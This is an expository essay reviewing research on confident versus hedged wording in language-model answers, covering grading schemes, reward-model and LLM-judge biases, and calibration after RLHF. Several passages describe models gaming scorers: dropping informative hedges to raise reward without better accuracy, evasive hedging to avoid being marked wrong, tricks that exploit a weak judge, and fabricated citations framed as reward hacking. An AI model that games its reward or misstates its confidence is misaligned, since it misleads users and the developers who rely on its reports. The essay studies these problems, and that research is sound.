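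This is good evidence about what accuracy scores reward, but weaker evidence that optimizing for those scores made models bluff. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the 2025 work he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. It tries to do so by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, where the model is about equally incapable but the honest answer is different.

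Models also follow the arithmetic only roughly. When the *Nature* researchers stated the marking scheme in the question, all four models abstained more as the stakes rose. But with 3 or 9 points off for an error, each of them still scored below zero without the error-reducing technique, so they would have done better by never answering. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained a small model on the deduction, with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt. The model did make fewer errors. But it refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when a wrong answer cost nothing. The derivation describes a model that knows its own confidence and acts on it, and training on the deduction didn't produce one. (Wu and colleagues got further by having the model state its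 confidence and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule.)

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a different objection, that the deductions would reduce hallucinations but spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Voters in Chatbot Arena do mark outright refusals down. If people would rather have a guess, a test that gives nothing for "I don't know" may be closer to what they want than Kalai and colleagues allow. Kalai and colleagues accept that users seldom state a threshold and that the right deduction depends on the case. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

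### Abstaining and hedging

So far the argument has been about abstaining. Four of the five possible answers to the Vanuatu question name Port Vila, with varying confidence. A grader who checks only the city must give those four the same mark, and only "I don't know" gets a different one. For the 60% model, the expected mark for naming Port Vila is 0.6 under right-or-wrong marking and −0.6 with 3 points off for errors.

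Right-or-wrong marking therefore explains why the model names a city when it is unsure, but it gives the model no reason to add or omit "I think". Because the hedged and plain versions score the same, the RLHF formula leaves the model hedging as often as before. Right-or-wrong marking alone can't produce the penalty on hedges that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

Deducting points for errors wouldn't make the model hedge either. "I think it's Luganville" loses 3 points, just as "It's Luganville" does. A model that responded perfectly to a threshold of 75% could state any answer above that confidence without hedging and decline to answer below it. A reader who knew the threshold would learn that a plain answer meant at least 75% confidence, but couldn't tell 76% from 99%.

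Kalai and colleagues write that their 2025 paper deals with the "top-level decision of what is said", and in 2026 they call the division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple". They would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well. OpenAI recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, which would require a grader that reads the wording and can judge whether it is appropriate.

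Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several passages of text, using the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which ignores expressed confidence. The model got 63% of the questions right. Its expected calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, training raised its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46 and hardly changed its accuracy.

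Yet the reward never depended on the model's stated confidence, which the researchers asked for only during testing. In the MIT EECS news article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Mehul Damani says that standard training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know". The missing incentive can explain why the model didn't correct its overconfidence, which was already severe before training, but it doesn't as easily explain why the overconfidence grew. One possible explanation is drift. The researchers didn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, so habits that didn't affect the reward could change.

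Several later works supplement this view with an explanation based on raters' preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes guessing to right-or-wrong benchmarks and adds that reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists scoring and human preferences as separate sources of hallucination, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) calls DeVilling's criticism of RLHF complementary to that of Kalai and colleagues. On this reading, marking schemes lead a model to answer when it is unsure, and raters' preferences then shape how it words the answer.

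Some hedges do lose marks, which supports the people who blame the marking scheme. A model that is unsure of a birthday might hedge by giving a vague answer, such as "sometime in autumn". A grader looking for a date will mark this wrong, while "September 30" has some chance of being right. Hedges also lose marks under exact matching, where a program compares the answer with the key character by character. It would reject "I think Port Vila" if the key is "Port Vila". That gives a model a reason to keep hedges out of the final answer, though not out of the sentences around it.

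The most general reply is that graders treat a hedged answer as a partial abstention. Readers seem to do the same. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw a hedge usually chose to look the answer up, much as they would after "I don't know". Suppose a grader thinks an answer has probability q of being right, and counts a share h of hedged answers as "no answer". The plain version then scores q on average, and the hedged version scores q × (1 − h). With q = 0.6 and h = 0.25, the scores are 0.60 and 0.45. A marking scheme meant to ignore tone therefore takes a quarter of the marks off a hedged answer, even if no grader likes a confident tone for its own sake.

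If this reply is right, the loss from hedging is q × h, so it should be largest for answers that look right and zero for answers the grader identifies as wrong, which earn nothing whether hedged or not. A fixed bonus for confident wording would not produce this pattern. If errors lose points, hedging an answer identified as wrong should even raise its score, because an abstention loses fewer points than a mistake. But Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalised hedges on wrong answers. Partial abstention can explain that only if the reward models failed to identify many of those answers as wrong.

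## The view that direct answers deserve higher scores

On a third view, the preference for confident wording is partly correct. Graders may be right to mark down a hedged answer if they do so because readers can do less with it. A correct answer is more useful when stated directly, especially since many hedges carry no information. Unhedged answers are also correct more often, so it makes sense for even a scorer that can't check facts to rate them higher. This last argument holds for answers written without the score in mind, but it fails when developers train a model on the score.

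### What a hedge costs the reader

Someone who needs the capital of Vanuatu for a form can copy down the reply "Port Vila" right away. If the reply is "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure", they will probably look it up, which wastes their time if the answer was right.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which gives guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues propose much the same order for reward models. This order favours plain wording only when the answer is right. If the five outcomes score 10, 7, 0, −4 and −10 points, then for the model that is 60% sure of Port Vila, a plain statement has an expected score of 2, a hedged one 2.6 and "I don't know" 0. At 80% confidence, the plain statement has an expected score of 6 and the hedged one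 4.8. Other numbers would change the confidence level at which the two score equally, but with any numbers in that order, there is some level below which a hedge scores better than a plain statement.

OpenAI also advises models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should change the user's behavior, and to be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm. Under this advice, a model can omit a small doubt about a quiz answer but must mention the same doubt about a drug dose.

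Misplaced hedges can make people reject good answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a human describes a piece and an AI player picks one and places it. The human usually can't see the AI's board. Participants took the human's role and decided whether to accept each move. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges only to wrong moves. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, and people still accepted most of the right ones.

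In another version, the researchers added the same hedges wherever the AI player had reported high uncertainty. The reported uncertainty was a poor guide to the player's errors: 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. When a right move was hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. This drop is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers present it as a description, not a tested result.

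Hedges placed like this are uninformative, because they appear almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones. A chatbot that ends every reply with "I may be wrong" is the extreme case. Readers may still react to such hedges, as the participants apparently did, so a scorer that penalizes these hedges helps readers.

### Tone as evidence of correctness

Suppose a scorer cannot determine whether the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila or Luganville and has to pick the answer more likely to be right. Whether it should consider tone depends on how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong.

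In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each of 142 factual questions from standard tests twice, once in full and once without the main thing it referred to. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same. The prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedging was unprompted. Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and classed their wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between, which covered plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely".

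Of 1,420 replies, 1,169 were attempts to answer, and most of the others were requests for the missing information. The counts below were calculated from the study's percentages, and "unhedged" combines the assertive and middle levels.

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Unhedged | 579 | 390 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All | 651 | 518 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

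A scorer that can't check facts and estimates only the chance of correctness should therefore prefer the unhedged answer. Suppose a hedged and an unhedged answer conflict, exactly one is right, and their errors are otherwise independent. At these rates, the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of nearly 1, several times the gap implied by the 2024 search of preference data. Raters who knew nothing about the subject could justify a stronger preference against hedges than the one found in that search.

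The pattern also appears in other models and in prompted hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 to express their certainty, hedged answers were right less often.

A hedge should also raise the scorer's estimate of the chance of error from 44% to 64%, while the absence of one should lower it only to 40%, because most answers have no hedge. Even a scorer designed purely to estimate correctness would penalise hedges heavily and give plain statements little extra credit. This resembles the uneven preference Zhou and colleagues found among raters.

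Still, tone is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. They also report an AUROC of 0.56, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would be no better than guessing, and 1 would be perfect.

Tone was an even weaker guide to accuracy when the question lacked information. By the same calculation as in the table, unhedged answers were wrong about 35% of the time when the question was complete and 49% when it wasn't, but nothing in their tone showed this difference. Hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time in both cases.

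The coding of tone may have hidden some of the signal, since the middle level includes mild hedges. The coding was also hard to apply. The raters reached only moderate agreement at first (0.498, where 1 is perfect) and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the wording. Half the test questions were deliberately incomplete, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to how often these models are wrong in ordinary use.

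Models also differ in how often they hedge. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which tests ways of combining a model's own knowledge with retrieved documents, a Qwen model used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for a Llama model. An unhedged answer is less informative when it comes from a model that seldom hedges. If a scorer ranks both models' answers without information about which model wrote each one, its rankings partly reflect how often each model hedges.

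Even if tone were a strong signal of correctness, it would justify only some of the preference for plain wording. The plain and hedged versions of one answer are equally correct, so their tone gives an AI judge that sees both no evidence about correctness. A reward model scores each answer separately and can't make that comparison. It might reasonably give the hedged version a lower score as an estimate of correctness, but only if it can't determine from the content whether the answer is right.

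### Why the argument fails under training

In the cases so far, the answers were written before anyone scored them. The same is true when a developer generates several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, so choosing an unhedged draft is a reasonable bet. Training on the scores is different because it changes how the model writes.

Suppose a scorer gives every answer its chance of being right according to the table above, 0.598 if unhedged and 0.36 if hedged. Before training, the average score is 0.557, exactly the models' accuracy. Now suppose training removes hedges and changes nothing else, and the answers that lose their hedges are wrong as often as the other hedged ones.

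| Hedges removed | Unhedged answers that are wrong | Average score | Accuracy | Errors that carry a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 0.557 | 55.7% | 128 |
| Half | 42.5% | 0.577 | 55.7% | 64 |
| All | 44.3% | 0.598 | 55.7% | 0 |

The average score rises by four points although the answers are no more accurate. Each unhedged answer still scores 0.598, but unhedged answers are now wrong as often as answers in general. This is the limiting case, in which no hedges remain, whereas the penalty for drifting from the starting model would normally preserve some.

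The rise is only four points because the models hedged just 17% of their answers to begin with, but the loss to readers is larger. Someone who looked up every hedged answer would have caught 128 of the 518 errors before training and would catch none of them afterwards.

A model with more reliable hedges would gain even more by dropping them. If a model had the same accuracy but hedged every wrong answer and no right one, the scorer could give unhedged answers 1 and hedged answers 0 without ever making a mistake. If the model then stopped hedging, its average score would rise from 0.557 to 1, though its answers would be no better.

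Developers could refit the scorer to the new answers. It would then learn that an unhedged answer is right 55.7% of the time, which would correct the inflated average. Refitting couldn't recover the lost information, because every answer would sound the same.

Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. The sender loses nothing by sending it, and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the truth known. A friend who isn't sure when the train leaves will say so, because neither of you wants to miss it. But if the sender benefits whenever the receiver is convinced, every sender will claim to be certain, and the receiver should ignore the claim. A scorer that rewards a confident tone without checking the facts gives the model the same incentive as that sender.

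A length penalty may lower the score of a plain statement less than that of a hedged one, because the plain statement is shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length, a common remedy for reward models that favour long answers, strips out hedges. It doesn't directly test whether the trained model's score then depends more on stated confidence.

Tone could remain informative if the scorer penalized confident errors more than hedged ones. But to do that, the scorer would have to identify wrong answers at least some of the time, and the argument from evidence starts from the premise that it can't.

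### Hedging to avoid being marked wrong

Models can also learn to hedge for the sake of the score, which is why *ClaimDiff-RL* penalises surplus hedges in image captions. Its judge looks for differences between a caption and a reference description and checks each one against the image. A caption that mentions "a blue or possibly green car" is harder to fault than one that commits to a colour. With the penalty, the reward is:

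R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − ⌊L/90⌋))

R is the reward based on errors, n is the number of hedging phrases and L is the caption's length in words. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so the caption gets one free hedge for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption with six hedges gets two free and is penalized for the other four. The formula multiplies its reward by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, which would reduce a reward of 0.60 to 0.40.

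Whether this discourages evasion depends on how much the model gains by being vague. Under one of the two reward schemes, a caption gets a reward of 0.5 if its errors weigh the same as the reference's. If the judge finds ten differences, avoiding one serious error through vagueness raises the reward to 0.55, and the penalty for one surplus hedge lowers it to just under 0.5. With only five differences, avoiding the error raises the reward to 0.6 and the penalty lowers it only to 0.54, so the model still gains by hedging.

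In training, the penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 phrases per 100 words to 0.89. In a 250-word caption, that is a drop from about four hedges to about two, the number allowed before the penalty applies. The number of invented details per caption hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it), nor did the number of omissions (0.76 and 0.80). If the missing hedges had expressed real doubt, the model would probably have made more errors or left more out. The test used only 160 images, but it suggests that most of the surplus hedges didn't express real doubt.

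Besides being vague, a model can avoid commitment by offering several alternatives. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models against a small AI judge and found several tricks that raised the score, including putting alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

An honest hedge differs from an evasive one partly in what it does to the claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on two accounts from linguistics. George Lakoff (1973) wrote that hedges can make a concept's boundaries more or less fuzzy, while Fraser (2010) emphasised that they let speakers show how committed they are to a statement. "I think it's Port Vila" weakens the commitment but leaves the claim intact, so it would still be wrong if the capital were Luganville.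 "It's one of the larger towns, perhaps Port Vila or Luganville" makes the claim so loose that it is hard to mark wrong.

But the wording alone doesn't show whether an answer that names both towns is honest or evasive. It is honest if the model gave each town a 50% probability, but evasive if the model was 99% sure of Port Vila. A scorer needs some access to the writer's grounds to tell the difference.

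The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* can partly check whether a hedge is warranted, because it sees the image that the caption describes. Its instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear and allow it when the image is ambiguous. But the formula counts phrases such as "hard to tell" and "approximately" wherever they occur, so an accurate caption for a foggy photograph can lose marks for hedges that the instructions would allow. The instructions can also penalise a hedge that matches the model's own confidence. For example, a model with poor vision may be unsure whether a plainly blue car is blue, but its hedge would still count as an error. When a model answers from memory, the judge has no image to consult.

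Some hedges are easier to check because they identify the source of the doubt. A model asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" could reply, "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache." A scorer can see from the question that the name is missing, and the reader knows what to confirm. OpenAI recommends similar wording, such as "If I understand what you mean", when the source of the uncertainty might matter. Sadi and colleagues found that only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

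## Can confident wording outweigh a correct answer?

If direct answers deserve higher scores only when they are right, a scorer that knows the facts should follow the order that Fein and colleagues propose:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

where r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one and U is an added expression of uncertainty. In this order, tone only settles comparisons between answers that are equally right or equally wrong.

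The other two explanations predict something different. A fixed bonus for confident wording would favour the plain version of an answer even when the answer is wrong, and could make a plain wrong answer score higher than a hedged right one. If graders instead treat a hedge as a partial abstention, hedging should not lower the score of an answer they know is wrong.

Researchers have tested this by taking answers they know to be right or wrong and changing only how confident the wording is. Depending on the test, adding a hedge to right answers reduces their favourable verdicts either very little or by about half.

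### Judges with an answer key

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built a test called PolyJudge-Uncertain from 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a deliberately wrong alternative. They put every question into English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In each language they wrote both answers with and without an opening such as "I think", which gave 5,120 answers. They gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reference answer. In pairwise comparisons it could choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

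| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge chose the plain answer almost every time when both answers were right, although it could have declared a tie. But it chose the hedged answer in all but three of the comparisons where only that answer was right, so tone rarely outweighed correctness for this judge.

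None of the explanations neatly fits the pairs of wrong answers. A fixed bonus for plain wording should have broken these ties too, but the judge still scored 89% of the pairs as ties. Partial abstention fits better because it predicts ties here. The hedged version should have won under the order that Fein and colleagues propose, yet when the judge did pick a winner, it chose the plain version about four times as often as the hedged one.

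Datta and Baitalik add that the judge may have preferred plain answers to hedged ones because plain answers are closer in format to the reference answers, which are short and direct. This explanation has little to do with confidence. They tested only one judge with one prompt, and they describe the result as a case study.

They also had the judge mark answers one at a time, and the preference disappeared. The judge accepted 99.84% of the plain right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. In their pilot, the rates were 95% for plain answers and 60% for hedged ones. But the pilot used only five questions, with 20 right answers in each style, so the gap came from seven answers. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous templates, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates, added quality checks and used far more questions, and the gap vanished. They conclude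 that the pilot's gap was largely an artefact of how they had built the test.

EMBER has a similar setup but very different results. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a hedge or a strengthener to each answer, using the twenty most common phrases of each kind in chatbots' replies. Five LLM judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and judged whether that version was correct.

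The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers (844 right, 156 wrong) that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

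Hedging halved Llama-3-8B's acceptance of right answers but lowered Llama-3-70B's by only 3 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust, but GPT-4o doesn't fit that pattern well, since its acceptance fell by 19 points. Strengtheners lowered acceptance of right answers by at most 5 points.

Llama-3-8B evidently made little use of the answer key, since it accepted more than half of the unhedged wrong answers. It rejected hedged answers far more often, whether they were right or wrong. This improved its accuracy on wrong answers, but because most of the answers were right, its overall accuracy fell from 87% to 54%.

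GPT-4-turbo appears to accept slightly more right answers when they contain a hedge, but that result is doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. According to the appendix, hedging turned about 17 correct verdicts into mistakes on just one of the two question sets, while the main results allow for only about five across both.

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the items to nine people, three for each version. They reached the correct verdict on 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of answers with strengtheners and 87.0% of hedged ones, which is one fewer correct verdict in 300. They had the key and only had to decide whether each answer matched it. The result shows that people can ignore tone when they have something to compare an answer with. This is consistent with the 2023 finding that crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text, because those workers had to find the errors themselves.

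About a fifth of EMBER's hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "Seems unlikely", which are hard to attach to an answer without changing its meaning. Rejecting "It seems unlikely, but Port Vila" would not be an obvious mistake. But if such phrases had often changed the meaning, people in the human check should have rejected those answers too, and they hardly ever did.

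### Scorers without a key

In the other half of EMBER, the judges had no reference answer. They saw an instruction, such as to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds, with one correct and one incorrect response, and had to pick the correct one. Lee and colleagues made nine versions of each of 823 pairs, combining plain, hedged and strengthened wording, and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

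| Judge | Both plain | Right one hedged, wrong one plain | Fall in points | Cost of the hedge as a score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 30.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 19.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

Llama-3-8B chose the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged right one, so tone outweighed correctness on average for this judge. GPT-4o chose the plain wrong answer in only about one pair in nine, and in most of those pairs it had also chosen the wrong answer when both were plain.

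The last column converts the fall in accuracy into a score gap using the Bradley–Terry formula. The conversion treats all pairs as equally hard, which they aren't, so it is useful only for comparing judges. By this measure, hedging lowers an answer's score about half as much with GPT-4o as with Llama-3-8B, yet GPT-4o's accuracy falls only a sixth as much. The rest of the difference comes from the starting gap in favour of the right answer, which is 2.6 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for Llama-3-8B. A judge with a large starting gap can therefore still penalise hedges considerably without the penalty often changing its choice.

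In EMBER, plain wording can outweigh correctness, but adding a strengthener such as "I'm certain" didn't help wrong answers. All five judges chose the hedged right answer more often when the wrong one began with a strengthener than when it was plain. Llama-3-8B, for example, chose the right answer in 52.2% of pairs with a strengthener and 46.8% of pairs without one.

When neither answer is clearly better, tone has more influence. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither might be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons. After they added hedges to its outputs, it won 22.8%, so a ranking based on this judge would have placed the weaker model first.

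Zhou and colleagues list assertiveness as one of twelve biases in AI judges, and they measured it on full replies to users' requests. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, draws on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two chatbot replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the better reply to sound less confident and the worse one to sound more confident, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten replies, and the researchers kept the 351 of 500 pairs for which it chose the same reply as people originally had.

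Their metric, the bias sensitivity rate, counts how often a judge abandons a correct verdict:

rate = verdicts that were right before rewriting and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before rewriting

Counting only the pairs that a judge first got right helps to separate bias from ignorance. The rate was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 68.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to grade text. Selene, another specialised judge, had a rate of 43.8% even though it chose the better reply 80.1% of the time before the rewriting, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee that a judge will resist tone.

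Some of these flips must be noise, because an inconsistent judge changes its verdict even when nothing relevant has changed. A judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%. Prometheus did worse than that, so inconsistency can't explain its result. The low rates are harder to interpret. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 flips from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which suggests that a fair number of its errors had little to do with the injected cue.

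The filtering may also have made the test easier. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove pairs in which the rewriting had changed which reply was better, but it would also have removed any pair in which the tone misled Gemini. A strong judge could still find the better reply in the remaining pairs, so a similar judge should do well on them.

JudgeBiasBench also includes reward models. Skywork's earlier model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a rate of 21.6%, and its successor on the same base had a rate of 6.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer version's larger and better-curated preference data. On this evidence, better data seems to remove most of the preference for assertive wording.

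The hedging test by Fein and colleagues suggests otherwise. They used questions from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and checked how often a reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one. Then they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer only. In the table, the hedged column is the average result across the four sets, and the plain column is that average plus the reported drop from hedging.

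| Reward model | Right answer wins, both plain (%) | Right answer wins when hedged (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50 | 40 | 9.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 59 | 28 | 30.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 76 | 53 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 75 | 52 | 22.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 73 | 46 | 27.1 |

Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and the three most accurate models dropped to near chance. The OpenAssistant model fell least, but it was already near chance and had little accuracy to lose. On school mathematics, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs. A developer who used that score to choose between two such drafts would pick the wrong answer nearly three times out of four.

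### Why the results differ

The Skywork model that lost 27 points in this test had a rate of only 6.3% in JudgeBiasBench. The results are easier to compare as a share of correct verdicts, and a fall from 73% to 46% means that at least 37% of the model's correct verdicts flipped. By the same calculation, the AllenAI model's rate was at least 30% here, compared with 20.7% in JudgeBiasBench. It looks much worse than Skywork's model in JudgeBiasBench but slightly better in this test, so neither result can be treated as a fixed property of the reward model.

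The answers themselves probably explain much of this. In the test by Fein and colleagues, the answer is a single sentence, and the hedge makes up more than half of it. A better reply in HelpSteer3 usually has other merits, such as completeness or clearer instructions, which remain when it sounds less sure. The hedge may also be odd in a math answer, because people seldom write "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 18" after working out a problem correctly, and a reward model may have learned this from its training data. The pilot of PolyJudge-Uncertain shows how far unnatural wording can distort a result.

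The effect of wording also depends on whether a judge sees one answer or two, but neither format is always safer. GPT-4o-mini showed no preference for plain wording when it marked single answers but almost always preferred it when comparing two correct ones, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to show a small preference. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in EMBER, losing 19 points on single answers with an answer key and only 5 on pairs without one. A hedge can push a single answer just below the standard for "correct", whereas a hedged answer in a pair only has to look better than the other answer, which is easy when the other is wrong. Pairwise comparison therefore gives tone the most influence when the answers are equally good. However, EMBER's two halves also used different tasks, so format may not fully explain the difference.

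The procedure an AI judge follows can change how much confident wording sways it, even when the materials stay the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had AI judges compare two summaries of a document, with signs of confidence added to one of them. In the ordinary format, these cues shifted outcomes by 0.04 to 0.11, as a proportion of comparisons. The shift grew to between 0.08 and 0.14 when the judge had to reason through a list of criteria before choosing. It shrank to at most 0.02 when the judge first had to write down evidence from the document and could not revise it afterwards. A list of criteria can apparently give a judge more ways to justify a choice that tone has already influenced, while evidence recorded first works more like an answer key that the judge can check the summaries against.

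For a scorer that has no answer key and can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, tone is some evidence of correctness, since Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones. A scorer that can distinguish them without a key should give a higher score to the hedged version of any answer it classifies as wrong.

Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions that each reward model got right from those it got wrong. When a model gets a question wrong, it has scored some wrong answer above the right one, so its preference for the plain version of the right answer should be weaker. For Skywork's Llama model, that preference was only slightly weaker: it preferred the plain version in 93–100% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly, and in 87–100% when it had not. This counts against partial abstention and is much closer to what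 a fixed penalty on hedges would produce.

The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 23.5% of the time when it had not, which is roughly what the proposed order requires. But on school mathematics, the same model preferred the plain version more than 99% of the time in both cases.

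A reward model that penalises a hedge almost regardless of the answer can still take some account of the answer when it scores an explicit confidence label. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and checked which label each reward model scored highest. If a model's scores reflected its own knowledge, it should have favoured higher confidence on the questions it got right. The correlation between the preferred label and getting the question right was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, the highest of the five, and zero for the OpenAssistant model.

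More recent AI judges can usually answer standard test questions correctly, and tone seldom leads them to choose a wrong answer there. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another model rewrote the wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right ones with phrases such as "It is possible that". With a prompt that didn't mention bias, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

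Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so tone may not have caused all of the errors. But it can't have caused more errors than the judges made, which was 5 out of 500 for Claude and fewer than 40 for each of the others. TruthfulQA has been public for years, and many of its questions may have been in the judges' training data. The test is therefore weaker evidence about obscure questions, where a judge has little besides the wording to go on.

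Invented evidence misled the models much more than a confident tone did. When Yin and colleagues added made-up citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones unadorned, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma, which is about chance level. Lack of knowledge can't be the full explanation, because when the researchers had Claude review its verdicts, it often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false. It still labelled the verdict unbiased, giving the answer's relevance to the question as the reason.

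## Does the preference pass into trained models?

A reward model that penalizes hedges does harm if a language model trained on its scores learns to sound surer without becoming more accurate. Under the RLHF formula, even a modest score gap could remove most hedges, but the formula describes an optimum that real training doesn't reach. Researchers have therefore compared models before and after training. Some count the hedges in a model's prose, some ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and some read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Training can shift one of these measures without shifting the others.

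### Hedges before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* compares three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The first, davinci, is a base model, trained only to predict text. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty. The base model and the fine-tuned model produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

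The reward model that the team tested scored strengtheners well below plain statements, but it scored hedges lower still. Most of the prompts asked for some expression of certainty, which in effect left a choice between a strengthener and a hedge. A model trained with RLHF on that reward model should therefore choose the strengthener. OpenAI's own reward model may have scored strengtheners and hedges differently.

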